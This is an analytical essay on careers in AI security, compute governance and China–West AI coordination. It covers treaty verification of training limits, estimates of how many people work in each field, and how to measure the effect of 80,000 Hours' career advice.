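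The case for controls doesn't rest entirely on that network, though. An adviser to the administration attacked the network, but the administration later restored some of the earlier licence requirements, in November 2026. For someone choosing a career, the criticism is also indirect evidence that advisers on this path have influence, since critics would otherwise have little reason to attack them. The criticism is also a reason to check who pays for a post and whether its holder would be free to argue the other side.

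### What a limit on training would require

The two strategies need many of the same tools. 80,000 Hours argues in its security guide that a treaty or a pause is very difficult to establish unless each side can confirm what the other is building and running. For example, the United States and China might agree that, for five years, neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless inspectors from both countries approve.

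A run that size needs ten times as many chips as the earlier example, or about 320,000 for 90 days. Someone cheating over a year would need about 79,000, which is 0.8% of the total in a world with 10 million advanced chips. A hardware specialist would therefore have to build a register that accounts for more than 99% of chips.

The register would initially be missing the smuggled chips. If the estimate of 450,000 is right and most still work, someone could use them to finish the forbidden run in about 64 days. The agreement would have to get these chips registered. But no Chinese company will declare smuggled chips if doing so leads to American sanctions, so the United States would probably have to offer an amnesty to the people its export enforcers have been pursuing.

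Chips that China makes itself are a bigger problem. Today inspectors could check a register against the sales records of a few companies, but those records won't include chips from Chinese factories. The more the controls cut China off from foreign suppliers, the more reason it has to build a separate supply chain, which inspectors could see only if Beijing let them in. This seems a stronger objection to long-lasting controls than the fear that they will stop the two sides from talking. Licensed sales with conditions might be a useful compromise. The H200 rule already requires applicants to list certain remote users, including those in China, which gives the American government information it wouldn't get from a ban.

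**Choosing what to measure.** China's draft export rules count a model's parameters, whereas this agreement counts the operations used in training. For a conventional model the two are related roughly by

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. A model with 2 trillion parameters reaches 10²⁷ operations after about 83 trillion tokens. One with 500 billion parameters gets there after 333 trillion, and would never come near China's threshold. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula overstates their training unless it counts only the ones in use. Negotiators who wrote a parameter limit because Beijing already had one would leave an easy way round it.

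Inspectors need to check training records that contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. To protect these secrets, a security specialist might design a sealed computer, built and checked by engineers from both countries, that repeats a sample of the training and reports only whether the results match. 80,000 Hours mentions several of the parts, including chips that sign statements about their identity and location, protected storage for the signing keys, and packaging that reveals tampering.

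Someone has to try to break all of this before anyone relies on it, since the likely cheater is a national government. The United States and China also both have to take part in the design. The Chinese government has been suspicious even of ordinary Nvidia chips, and it is unlikely to trust a tracking device that Congress ordered for export enforcement.

Protecting model weights matters more under such an agreement, because theft would become a way of cheating. If inspectors approved an American model above the limit and China stole it, China would have the model without a training run that inspectors could find. Security work that looks as if it only keeps American models from China would then also help enforce the agreement. An American agency could likewise cheat by stealing an approved Chinese model.

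The agreement would need terms that both sides can keep. A China specialist would have to notice, for example, that the export draft could forbid a Chinese company from handing over what the inspectors need. If the company trained its model on sensitive national data, a detailed record of the training might count as prohibited core technology. The agreement would then need an exemption, and somebody would have to know which ministries could grant one. American export law might need a matching exemption for what Chinese inspectors saw.

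All three specialists would also have work to do after the signing. Suppose that 5,000 chips in a data centre in western China stop reporting to the register, and the local managers turn the inspectors away. The hardware expert can calculate that 5,000 chips running for a year could do about 6% of a forbidden run, which isn't enough alone but could be part of something larger. The security expert can check whether someone has copied the chips' signing keys, or whether a faulty software update has stopped the chips from reporting. The China expert can work out whether the managers are hiding something or waiting for a ministry's permission that nobody has requested. If they need permission, the expert can request it through the incident channel before a US senator calls for new sanctions.

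## How many people work in these fields

China has plenty of engineers who could help design inspections that both countries trust, but hardly any of them are working on the problem. About 40 people met in Berkeley for a workshop on verifying AI agreements, and one participant's account, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as "still tiny". In discussing how to involve Chinese researchers, participants concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification.

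A count of people in these fields can include everyone with the skill, everyone who uses it for the recommended work, or only those who do that work because they worry about a catastrophe. These definitions give very different totals, and published figures don't all use the same one.

### Millions, hundreds or dozens

Millions of people work in information security, but far fewer work on the security problems that advanced AI creates. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving listed the organisations active on each of a dozen such problems and estimated how many people at each organisation contributed to relevant projects. The estimates add up to roughly 800 to 1,000 people, some of whom may be counted more than once.

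Much of that work is in areas that already get money and attention, such as securing critical infrastructure. Chaver's shortlist has five problems that are more neglected: protecting AI models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use them, verifying what computing power is doing, using AI workers that nobody fully trusts, and dealing with AI systems that run without permission. About 120 people have worked to make significant progress on these problems with existential risk in mind, which Chaver guesses is equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full-time.

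Depending on the definition, the field has millions of members, or about 900, 120 or 50. The definition matters because a recruit counts for more in a smaller field under the formula for neglectedness. One full-time recruit enlarges a field of 50 by 2% and a field of 900 by about 0.1%. All else equal, security looks 18 times as good a career on the narrowest definition as on the one that includes all AI-related security work.

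An adviser who wants to know how much work is being done should count everyone doing it, whatever their reasons. According to Chaver, IAPS was the first to publicly promote location verification for chips, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. The Nvidia engineers probably aren't included in any count of people working on existential risk, but IAPS couldn't have put the feature into Nvidia's products without them.

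The narrow count is more useful for work that only people worried about a catastrophe would pay for. Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to work on securing computers against AI systems that have escaped control. Chaver estimates that one to five people work on preventing, detecting and responding to such "rogue deployments", so one recruit would enlarge that group by at least a fifth. Between 30 and 40 people work on protecting model weights and algorithms from theft.

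Nobody in these counts was asked why they took the job. Chaver estimated the number of contributors to relevant projects, and other authors have mostly counted people by employer or topic. A RAND researcher who studies the theft of AI models may be worried about extinction or about American military secrets.

Part-time and temporary work also complicates the count. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Their fellowships add up to 18.5 years of work, so counting every fellow gives a figure four times as large as counting full-time equivalents.

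### Ten China specialists

80,000 Hours set the first target for any of the three paths in its 2018 guide to China. It thought it would be useful for effective altruism to have, "within the next few years", at least 10 people with good knowledge of both China and the problems the movement cared about. Each would need to have spent at least three years studying the relevant subjects, living in China, or both.

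80,000 Hours set the number at 10 so that several people could cover each major area. Its example had four people working on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else, which adds up to nine. Elsewhere, the guide gave the number as "up to 10–20". Both figures were for staffing a small movement and have little to do with how many people governments or AI companies might need.

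80,000 Hours thought it reasonable for 30 or more people to try the path seriously in order to end up with 10 experts, and to aim for a network of over 100 people within two years. This implies about one in three of those who tried would stay with it long enough to become useful, but 80,000 Hours gave no evidence for that ratio. The network target was also easy to meet if "network" was defined loosely, since a WeChat group for Chinese speakers interested in effective altruism already had about 100 members.

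80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have published a count against these targets, but it reported in its later review of the AI path that more people had begun exploring the area. It also estimated that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on coordination between China and the West over AI in 2021. It reached this figure by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of them were trying to improve coordination with China.

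The only data behind the 10% are in a footnote to the review. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours counted the staff of GovAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and found that 3 out of 60 worked on topics related to China. That is 5%, which would give 50 people rather than 100:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{3}{60} = 50$$

Those 60 people weren't a random sample of everyone in AI governance, since they came from two Western organisations and included affiliates and research fellows as well as regular staff. Even if they had been, finding 3 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 1% to 14%, or a total of 10 to 140 people. The estimate also changes from "less than 100" to "around 100" within two paragraphs, which turns an upper limit into a best guess.

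The method has two larger problems. It undercounts because neither organisation is Chinese. The Chinese policy institutes that 80,000 Hours recommends as employers have thousands of members between them, and some of those people surely work on cooperation over AI. It may also overcount, because a "China-related" researcher may be trying to prevent Chinese companies from buying chips. That person has the right expertise for the path but shouldn't count towards a total for coordination.

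*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), from the same charity, puts the total at about 400 full-time equivalents, up from an earlier figure of 300. If 100 of those 400 worked on coordination with China, they would be a quarter of the field, which is hard to believe when they made up only 5% of staff at two policy organisations. Applying that 5% to Hilton's total gives 20 people. The 2021 figure therefore probably uses a broader definition, which includes many people who worked on AI governance for reasons other than reducing existential risk.

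The wider field has grown since then. By September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, counting only people at organisations known for this work. If 5% of those 1,100 worked on China, that would be 55 people, but the share may have changed. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and none of the six main workstreams in its annual report was devoted to China. Some of its researchers may still study China in other projects, and a new employer such as Concordia AI could easily make up for a decline in China work at GovAI.

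It's more likely than not that at least 10 people now meet the original standard of three years' study, because Concordia AI and the Western think tanks together employ many people with that background. It's much less certain that 10 of them are also part of effective altruism, as the target required.

### A few dozen people in hardware

Nobody set a target for hardware. In his 2023 review for 80,000 Hours, Grunewald estimated that 3 to 12 full-time equivalents were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware in the middle of that year, and that 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. The combined 13 to 32 is 3% to 8% of Hilton's total for the whole field.

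He estimated the number by asking some people, adding up those he knew of, and allowing for uncertainty at the upper end. He included only people who focused on existential risk and did the work directly, not the operations staff at their organisations.

An author who belongs to a small field can count its members fairly well, and Grunewald worked at IAPS, one of the main organisations involved. But he was most likely to miss people he would have had trouble asking about, such as an engineer at a chip company who privately advises a government agency. The lower ends of his ranges are therefore more trustworthy than the upper ends.

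There is a standard way to estimate how many people a list has missed, which biologists use for counting fish. Two people make separate lists, and the number of names that appear on both shows how complete each list is. If one list has *a* names, the other has *b*, and *m* names are on both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose Grunewald had listed 16 people and a researcher in another country had listed 15, with 10 names in common. The estimate would be 24, three more than the 21 people on the two lists combined. This method is reliable only if the lists are independent. In a field where everyone goes to the same workshops, both researchers would know the same well-connected people and miss the same outsiders, so the true number would probably be higher than 24.

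Grunewald wanted more people whose knowledge came from years of studying or working with hardware, but he also didn't say how many of the 13 to 32 people he counted fitted that description. Some may not have, since an economist can forecast the price of computing power, and many people in compute governance learned about chips on the job. One recruit on a topic with no experts could be more valuable than several extra people on a popular topic.

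Chaver more recently estimated that 20 to 30 people contribute to verifying how data centres use computing power, which is only one part of compute governance. That would be 7 to 15 full-time equivalents if they divided their time in the same way as everyone on the shortlist. Grunewald's estimate of 10 to 20 covered all of compute governance except forecasting, including verification, export controls and supply chains. Verification has therefore probably grown, but the figures are too rough to show by how much.

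The security total also includes Chaver's verification experts. Someone who designs tamper-proof chips for inspections is both a hardware expert and a security expert, so adding the two fields' totals would count that person twice.

### Security, from a handful to over a hundred

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy made the only numerical forecast for security. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* estimated demand for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise to work on reducing catastrophic risks, mostly in jobs related to AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years, and that it was at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

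They didn't show a calculation. They drew on their experience of trying to hire for Open Philanthropy and its grantees, and on discussions with people at several AI and policy organisations. This gave them a good view of demand at the time, when one funder probably knew most of the employers, but little basis for predicting demand in 2029.

Chaver's count is the best since then. It is more systematic than either of the 80,000 Hours estimates because it starts from a list of organisations for each problem. Its figures are also consistent with one another. The ranges for the shortlist, including one for work on protecting training data, add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119.

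Chaver called the investigation "relatively shallow", though, and warned that it had probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than in the other two fields. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how many people they employ to stop foreign spies from stealing their models, and government agencies have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

The 120 are also people who "have worked" on the problems, so some may have since moved on. If all of them are still active, the average person spends between a third and a half of a working week on the shortlist. It would be useful to know whether most of them do that, or whether 40 work on it full-time and 80 have contributed to one paper. A newcomer looking for a supervisor would much prefer the second, because someone with one day a week to spare can't supervise anyone.

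80,000 Hours' 2026 guide to AI security gives no headcount but describes the field as small and short of people. Postings on the 80,000 Hours job board provide some indirect evidence. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* reports that 683 postings between March 2023 and March 2026 were labelled information security. Six AI companies posted 314 of these, and universities posted another 45.

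The label is broad. Of the 683 postings, 192 also asked for research skills and 231 for software engineering, so many of the jobs were probably for programmers or researchers who needed to know some security. A company may have advertised the same job twice, or used one posting to hire several people. A few postings were only invitations to express interest. The numbers are enough to show that there are hundreds of openings, but not how many people filled them.

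The main figures for all three paths are below. A blank means that there doesn't seem to be a published figure.

| Path | Date | Number | Who or what it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 2018 | Target of at least 10 | People in effective altruism with three years' study or residence | 80,000 Hours |
| China | 2018 | Target of 30 or more | People seriously trying the path | 80,000 Hours |
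| China | 2018 | Target of over 100 | Members of a wider network | 80,000 Hours |
| China | 2021 | Under 100 | People working full-time on coordination over AI, for any reason | 80,000 Hours |
| China | 2026 | | | |
| Security | 2019 | Demand for 3–15 | Experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk | *Information security careers for GCR reduction* |
| Security | By 2029 | Demand for over 25 likely, over 75 plausible | The same | *Information security careers for GCR reduction* |
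| Security | Late 2025 or 2026 | About 120 people, or 40–60 FTE | Contributors to five problems, with existential risk in mind | Chaver |
| Hardware | Target | | | |
| Hardware | Mid-2023 | 3–12 FTE | People focused on existential risk who forecast AI progress | 80,000 Hours |
| Hardware | Mid-2023 | 10–20 FTE | People focused on existential risk in the rest of compute governance | 80,000 Hours |
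| Hardware | Late 2025 or 2026 | 20–30 people | Contributors to verification only | Chaver |

Security would probably be a larger field than the China path if both were counted by the same definition. Its narrow count is 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, compared with about 20 for China on the calculation from Hilton's total. The table's "under 100" for China is an upper limit that includes people with any motive, while the security figure is an estimate that leaves most people out, so the table doesn't show that the China path is the largest of the three fields.

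### Whether the 2019 forecast came true

The ten-year period Zabel and Muehlhauser considered ends in mid-2029, but demand has almost certainly passed 25 people already. Chaver's figure of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents covers only people in work, and demand also includes vacant posts.

Chaver's count includes policy researchers and AI engineers, so many of the people in it may not be security experts. Chaver thinks the field most needs mid-career security engineers, people with deep knowledge of AI infrastructure, and people who can write standards or persuade industry and government. It's possible that fewer than 25 of the full-time equivalents would have met the 2019 description of someone with significant security expertise. But the forecast was about how many such people employers wanted, and if an AI researcher fills a post because no security engineer applied, that is still evidence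 of demand for a security engineer.

The forecast of more than 75 is harder to judge. Both of its conditions have come true, as AI companies are now among the largest in the world and attackers use AI. Checking whether demand has reached 75 would require deciding which of the 683 postings were for jobs focused on catastrophic risk. If every posting were for a separate job that still existed, one in nine would be enough. If half were repeats or replacements for people who had left, it would take a little more than one in five. The job board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers important for the world, so the postings seem likely to meet either share.

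The 80,000 Hours job board once listed 28 open roles in safety, policy and security at Google DeepMind and another 28 at OpenAI. Nearly half of AI companies' postings over the three years were labelled as security. If the same was true of these 56 roles, about 27 were security jobs. Adding these to the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents already at work gives 67 to 87, not counting vacancies at Anthropic, RAND or any government.

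Demand has therefore probably passed 75 with more than two years to spare. The main doubt is whether an ordinary security engineer at Anthropic counts as "focused on" catastrophic risk. But Zabel and Muehlhauser had such teams in mind, since they argued that protecting leading AI projects from theft was one of the most useful things a security expert could do. If all security staff protecting frontier models count, demand is probably in the hundreds and their forecast was much too cautious.

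They deserve some credit for getting the direction right, but "more likely than not" and "plausible" are so vague that almost any result would have fit. If they meant that demand above 75 had a 20% chance, they underestimated the field's growth, whereas 45% would have been a good forecast. If they had given a probability, readers could now judge how far to trust their forecasts for 2036.

### Jobs without people and people without jobs

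The forecast was about posts and most of the later counts are about people, and the two can move quite differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field develops like this:

| | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that employers want to fill | 10 | 200 |
| People working in them | 2 | 120 |
| Vacant posts | 8 | 80 |
| Share of posts filled | 20% | 60% |

The number of people has grown sixtyfold and employers fill a much larger share of their posts, yet there are ten times as many vacancies. The headcount alone could mislead someone into thinking that the field no longer needed recruits. AI security may well have actually grown in a similar way, since Chaver's count is several times any plausible number for 2019, but employers were still short of people in 2026.

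Advertisements aren't a reliable measure of vacancies either, particularly for experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that most of the AI jobs on the charity's job board are for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers often tell the charity that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those jobs publicly. Only about 6% of 349 postings for leadership roles had the security label, or roughly 21 jobs in three years. An expert who saw so few senior posts on the board could easily underestimate the demand for senior people, because jobs for the people 80,000 Hours most wants to recruit into security are the least likely to appear there.

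Fellowships show the opposite problem, because fellows may not have posts to go to afterwards. GovAI had 74 fellows in a year when its research team grew by six, so nearly all of them had to look for work elsewhere. Some former participants in its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Counting the fellows as members of the field assumes that most of the others found similar jobs. The Horizon Institute's fellows already have posts in a government office or think tank, but only for the length of the fellowship. Most fellows at both organisations work on AI policy in general, and few specialise in security, China or chips.

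Some fields are small because nobody has funded more jobs. Participants in the Berkeley workshop wanted network engineers, cryptographers, people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, arms control veterans and experts on the Chinese AI industry. They also said verification was short of both funding and talent. If so, a cryptographer who offers to help may not find a paid job, and training ten more would only add to the number looking for one. Chaver likewise found that almost no organisations outside the AI companies build the technology, although research groups such as RAND and IAPS could take on more people.

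A shortage of jobs may limit the China path even more. In its review, 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how many full-time China specialists the long-term research groups could support, and it suggests volunteering or contracting for groups that can't offer a job. Full-time jobs in translation and company policy teams are also scarce.

This seems to contradict the survey in which AI safety employers named Mandarin speakers among the hardest people to hire. The most likely explanation is that employers want someone who speaks Mandarin and can also do another job, such as policy research or running a programme. There may be very few such people, and also very few jobs for people who specialise only in China. If so, a count of China specialists would miss most of the people employers are looking for.

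## How many of them entered because of the advice

A headcount of people in these fields can't show how many entered because of the advice. That number includes only people who read the advice, changed their plans, took a relevant job, and wouldn't have taken one otherwise. Fewer people remain at each step, and the evidence gets weaker.

Figures for September 2017, which 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) gives as a typical month, show how steep the fall is.

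| Step | People |
| --- | --- |
| Visited the website | 162,640 |
| Spent at least five minutes on a career review or problem profile | 3,042 |
| Applied for one-to-one advice | 225 |
| Received it | 41 |
| Expected to make a substantial change of plans within 18 months | About 8 |

The last row is a rough forecast, and not all of those eight people would have a new job. Of the people who made such changes in 2017, 80,000 Hours thought 40% were already having an impact. The others were still training or didn't yet have an offer from a graduate school. At that rate, of more than 160,000 visitors, about three of the eight who made changes would be doing useful work.

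Traffic is therefore a poor measure of how many people entered these careers. 80,000 Hours (2023) reports that calls and clicks on job vacancies both tripled between 2020 and 2022. The charity raised its marketing budget from $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022, but the employee in charge said that people who came through marketing seemed less inclined to use the advice. In 2025 it cut back on paid advertising because the ads weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough.

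### How 80,000 Hours scored a change of career

For years 80,000 Hours measured its success by counting "plan changes", meaning people who told it that they had changed their career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1000 according to how much extra good they expected from it, after allowing for the chance that the person would have made the change anyway. By the end of 2018, it had recorded the following totals across all careers (80,000 Hours, 2019).

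| Rating | Typical example | Number recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pledging to give part of one's income to charity, or switching degree subject | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 |
| 1000 | Something similar but about ten times as valuable | 1 |

Some people appear in two rows because 80,000 Hours left their old entry in the totals when it upgraded them. It also recorded five cases in which it thought it had made someone's career worse.

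Staff later decided that the ratings understated the best changes, and that weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 would be more accurate. With those weights, the 21 changes in the bottom two rows account for about 65% of the total value. One mistaken rating of 100 matters as much as about 200 mistaken ratings of 1, so the result depends heavily on judgements about a few individuals.

In an appendix, 80,000 Hours (2019) charted the top changes by priority path but gave no figure for China in the text. The number for 2018 can't have been large, because the charity recorded only 48 changes rated 10 or 100 that year across all fields. The China guide had also come out only that February, and people typically took about two years from first using the website to reporting a change rated 10. Information security and hardware weren't among the paths listed.

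None of the seven people whose stories 80,000 Hours told that year had become a specialist in information security, China or AI hardware. The closest was Michael Page, a former lawyer who had become a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He thought 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years sooner, which suggests he would have entered it anyway.

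It is hard to count how many people entered a field because of the advice when some would have entered later anyway. If advice brings ten people a year into a field two years early, the field has 20 more people at any given time, although nobody has ended up in a different career. Two years is a large gain when AGI may arrive by 2030, but it would be missed by counting only the people who changed careers.

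### What closer questioning found

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy contacted some of the people behind the highest-rated changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said the charity had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that it had overstated its effect on these changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls this the most important mistake the charity discovered that year.

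Staff at 80,000 Hours then tightened their standards, and five career changes formerly rated 100 or more no longer qualified. If all five were among the 21 recorded by the end of 2018, that is nearly a quarter. The staff had most overestimated their influence on people who already had ties to effective altruism, since the movement often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours' involvement. The same mistake would be easy to make with the three specialisms, because Open Philanthropy and the groups it funds encourage many of the same people to enter these careers.

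80,000 Hours replaced the old ratings with two new measures. For 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 plan changes that met written criteria and a net 11 new "top plan changes", which staff had investigated in depth. Both totals again covered every career path. 80,000 Hours also thought it had caused fewer changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget.

Brenton Mayer, who had been responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours, described the weaknesses of the in-depth measure in 2023. It took hundreds of hours and lagged years behind events. Two people could rate the same case differently, and so could one person on different days. Most of the evidence came from interviews conducted by 80,000 Hours staff, and people may be too polite to tell a career adviser that the advice made no difference. The charity couldn't publish the case studies, so outsiders couldn't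 check them.

Mayer also thought the measure captured only a small fraction of the charity's impact, since many people never report that an article or podcast influenced them. The number who do report it depends partly on how hard the charity asks. In 2018 it removed several prominent appeals from its website, and the number of people completing its impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909. The number of changes rated 1 fell by 23% that year, which staff thought was mostly because they had put less effort into finding them. So the old totals probably overstate the charity's influence on the people they include, and leave out many others it influenced.

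As of March 2023, 80,000 Hours hadn't repeated the case studies since 2020. Information security became a priority path the month after Mayer's comments, and AI hardware followed later that year. So the charity did its most careful measurement before it gave its strongest advice about two of the three paths.

### Calls, searches and a job board

80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives more recent figures on what each programme does, but does not split the figures by the three specialisms.

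| Programme | Result, all careers together | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | About 1,400 calls a year | People who received advice |
| Job board | 142 people known to have landed opportunities in 2024 | People who took a post or other placement |
| Candidate searches | 491 searches since 2023, with 24 known placements | Placements in which the search made some difference |

80,000 Hours thinks its job-board figures may be too low by up to a factor of three, because people report late or not at all. The true number for 2024 could therefore be as high as 426.

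The board's postings allow a rough guess at how many of these people went into security. It carried about 228 AI postings a year labelled information security, and it published 5,498 vacancies of all kinds in 2024. If people found security jobs in proportion to the postings, then

$$142 \times \frac{228}{5{,}498} \approx 6$$

or up to 18 if the undercount is as bad as it could be. But a security engineer who finds a job at OpenAI through the board might well have found it on OpenAI's own website. The engineer may also have chosen the field years before hearing of 80,000 Hours. Only some of the 6 to 18 would have done something else without the board, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

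The searches come closest to answering the last of the four questions, because 80,000 Hours counts only placements in which it thinks the search made a difference. Staff send a hiring manager a list of promising candidates, and the employer handles the rest of the hiring. About one search in 20 has led to such a placement, though some recent searches may still lead to one. The charity restarted the programme partly because there were more jobs in AI safety, policy and security. Even if half of the 24 placements made in two and a half years were in security, that would be 12 people.

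Advising is harder to judge. In 2024 people rated the calls' usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average, but someone can find a call useful without changing jobs. The old scores give a rough conversion rate. 80,000 Hours advised 545 people in its 2014–2016 and 2017 groups, and by the end of 2018 eight of them (1.5%) had made a change rated 100. At that rate, 1,400 calls would produce about 20 such changes, or 10 after correcting for the overstatement Cotra found. If a tenth of those were in the three specialisms, advising would add one person a year to all three combined.

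The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the conversion rate may be an underestimate, because some of the 545 changed careers after 2018 and the charity has since become more selective about whom it advises. Even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be only five people a year.

### Two hundred unanswered forms

Around 2017, 80,000 Hours put a form on its website for people who were thinking of becoming China specialists and wanted advice. It received about 200 responses, far more than the 30 people the 2018 guide hoped would seriously try the path, though this figure measures interest rather than careers.

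The form invited readers to "speak to us", but the responses went to a contractor, who didn't reply to the people he chose not to speak to. In mid-2020 staff learned that at least one person, and probably more, had taken the silence as a rejection from the main advising service. According to 80,000 Hours, this may have discouraged some of them from getting involved in effective altruism at all.

Besides disappointing a few readers, the mistake may have reduced the number of people who entered the path. In its 2018 appendix, 80,000 Hours found that almost all of the most valuable career changes involved some personal contact. When thirteen people whose changes were rated 100 named what had mattered most to them, five chose one-to-one advice, four chose talking to someone in the community, and only two chose reading the website. If that pattern also holds for China specialists, an article alone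 would have persuaded few of them, and the people who filled in the form were those most likely to act on a conversation.

### People who say the advice moved them

The clearest individual case is in security. A reader called Taymon commented under *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that the post had caused him to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, and that he would start the following Tuesday. He apparently already worked at Google, so this was a temporary move within the company. Someone later asked in the thread where the move had led but got no answer, so it's unclear whether he went on to protect anything that could cause a catastrophe.

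Similarly, the 2020 list clearly led a graduate student to look into AI hardware, but a plan made in 2021 doesn't show that the student entered the field. For China, the most visible example is Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who doesn't count because he had helped write the advice.

Stories like these show that the advice can work, but not how often it does. People who read an article and carry on as before rarely leave a comment, so the stories come mostly from readers who started a new job and had a reason to thank the writers.

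### Dividing the credit

Most people who change careers get help from more than one source. In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 61% of respondents called the charity the most influential of the effective altruist resources they had used. But 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and forum, had also influenced their plans.

The appendix to the 2018 review gives an example of why it is hard to credit a career change to one group's help. A person makes a change worth 50 units of good after getting help from two groups. If she needed both, each group can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100, because she wouldn't have changed careers without its help. If help from either group would have been enough, neither can claim any, because she would have made the change without it.

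| | She needed both groups | Either group was enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit by "what if this group hadn't existed?" | 50 each, 100 in total | 0 each, 0 in total |
| Shapley value | 25 each, 50 in total | 25 each, 50 in total |

The second row uses a method from game theory that averages what each group adds over every possible order of arrival. If she needed both groups, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 50. If either was enough, the first adds 50 and the second adds nothing. Each group averages 25 in both cases, and the shares always add up to the actual total. But the method doesn't account for effort, so a group that spent one hour with her gets as much credit as one that spent 49.

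80,000 Hours said it had considered other ways of sharing credit and found major problems with all of them. The first row is still the right one for a donor who wants to know what would happen if the charity closed. But it can be badly wrong as an estimate of how many people the whole movement brought into AI security, because Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and a fellowship could each honestly claim credit for the same engineer.

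A commenter on the 2017 review by 80,000 Hours was puzzled that the highest-rated changes seemed to be compared only with the same person staying in their old career. That comparison would ignore replaceability, meaning whom the employer would otherwise have hired.

### What else brought people in

All three fields would have grown without career advice, because AI companies, export controls, government AI institutes, fellowships and grants created jobs in them. The largest grant Open Philanthropy recommended on AI risks in 2019 launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. 80,000 Hours first suggested hardware as a career the following year.

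Grunewald counted the people working in hardware as of mid-2023, before 80,000 Hours published its full review of the career, so none of them can have entered because of that review, although the 2020 list may have influenced some. The effect of the advice on security is less clear, because 80,000 Hours made it a priority path five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI companies were about to grow quickly anyway.

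Each rival cause should leave different traces.

| Cause | Whom it would mostly bring in | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company hiring | Experienced security engineers | They came through a recruiter or a company's own advertisement |
| Export controls | Analysts of chips and Chinese industry | Hiring jumped after October 2022, even at organisations with no link to effective altruism |
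| Government institutes | Technical staff and civil servants | They were already working on AI and moved when the institute opened |
| Fellowships | Recent graduates | Fellows entered the field more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| Grants | Researchers at think tanks and nonprofits | Teams grew after a grant, whether or not an adviser recommended the career |
| Career advice | People from unrelated fields | They first considered the specialism after reading about it or speaking to an adviser |

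A person can fit several rows. Someone might read about chip policy on the 80,000 Hours website, win a fellowship and then take a grant-funded job. If any one of the three had been missing, they might have entered the field later or not at all.

### Data that would separate them

A randomised trial would give the cleanest answer. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, so it already turns many people away. It could choose by lot among borderline applicants and check a few years later what both groups were doing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need roughly

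$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who change careers without and with a call. If advice raises the share from 5% to 10%, about 430 people in each group would be enough. If it raises the share who enter AI security from 1% to 2%, each group needs about 2,300, which is more than a year and a half of all the charity's calls. A trial could therefore show whether advising works in general, but it would struggle to show the effect on one specialism.

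Comparing fields would need less cooperation. If the number of people entering AI security doubled after April 2023, while the number entering a similar field that 80,000 Hours hadn't promoted rose by 80%, advice would probably explain only a small part of the growth. A fair comparison would be hard to find because 80,000 Hours tends to promote fields in which it already expects demand to rise.

It would also help to record people's intentions before they get jobs. 80,000 Hours began using its website's user portal in 2026 for a census of people who want to work on AI risk. An earlier survey of this kind reached over 150 organisations and individuals recruiting staff or co-founders. If the charity recorded each person's intended specialism and checked again after two years, it could show how many of those aiming to work on security, China or hardware had entered those fields. The census would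 still miss people who had never heard of it, including most security engineers in industry.

The most practical option is probably to interview people already in these fields. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program 1 achievements* (2022) describes a similar approach, in which a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy interviews everyone it places and adjusts its results for what would have happened otherwise. For the three specialisms, the interviewer would need to start from a list of everyone in each field, because a list of 80,000 Hours users would be mostly people who remember being advised.

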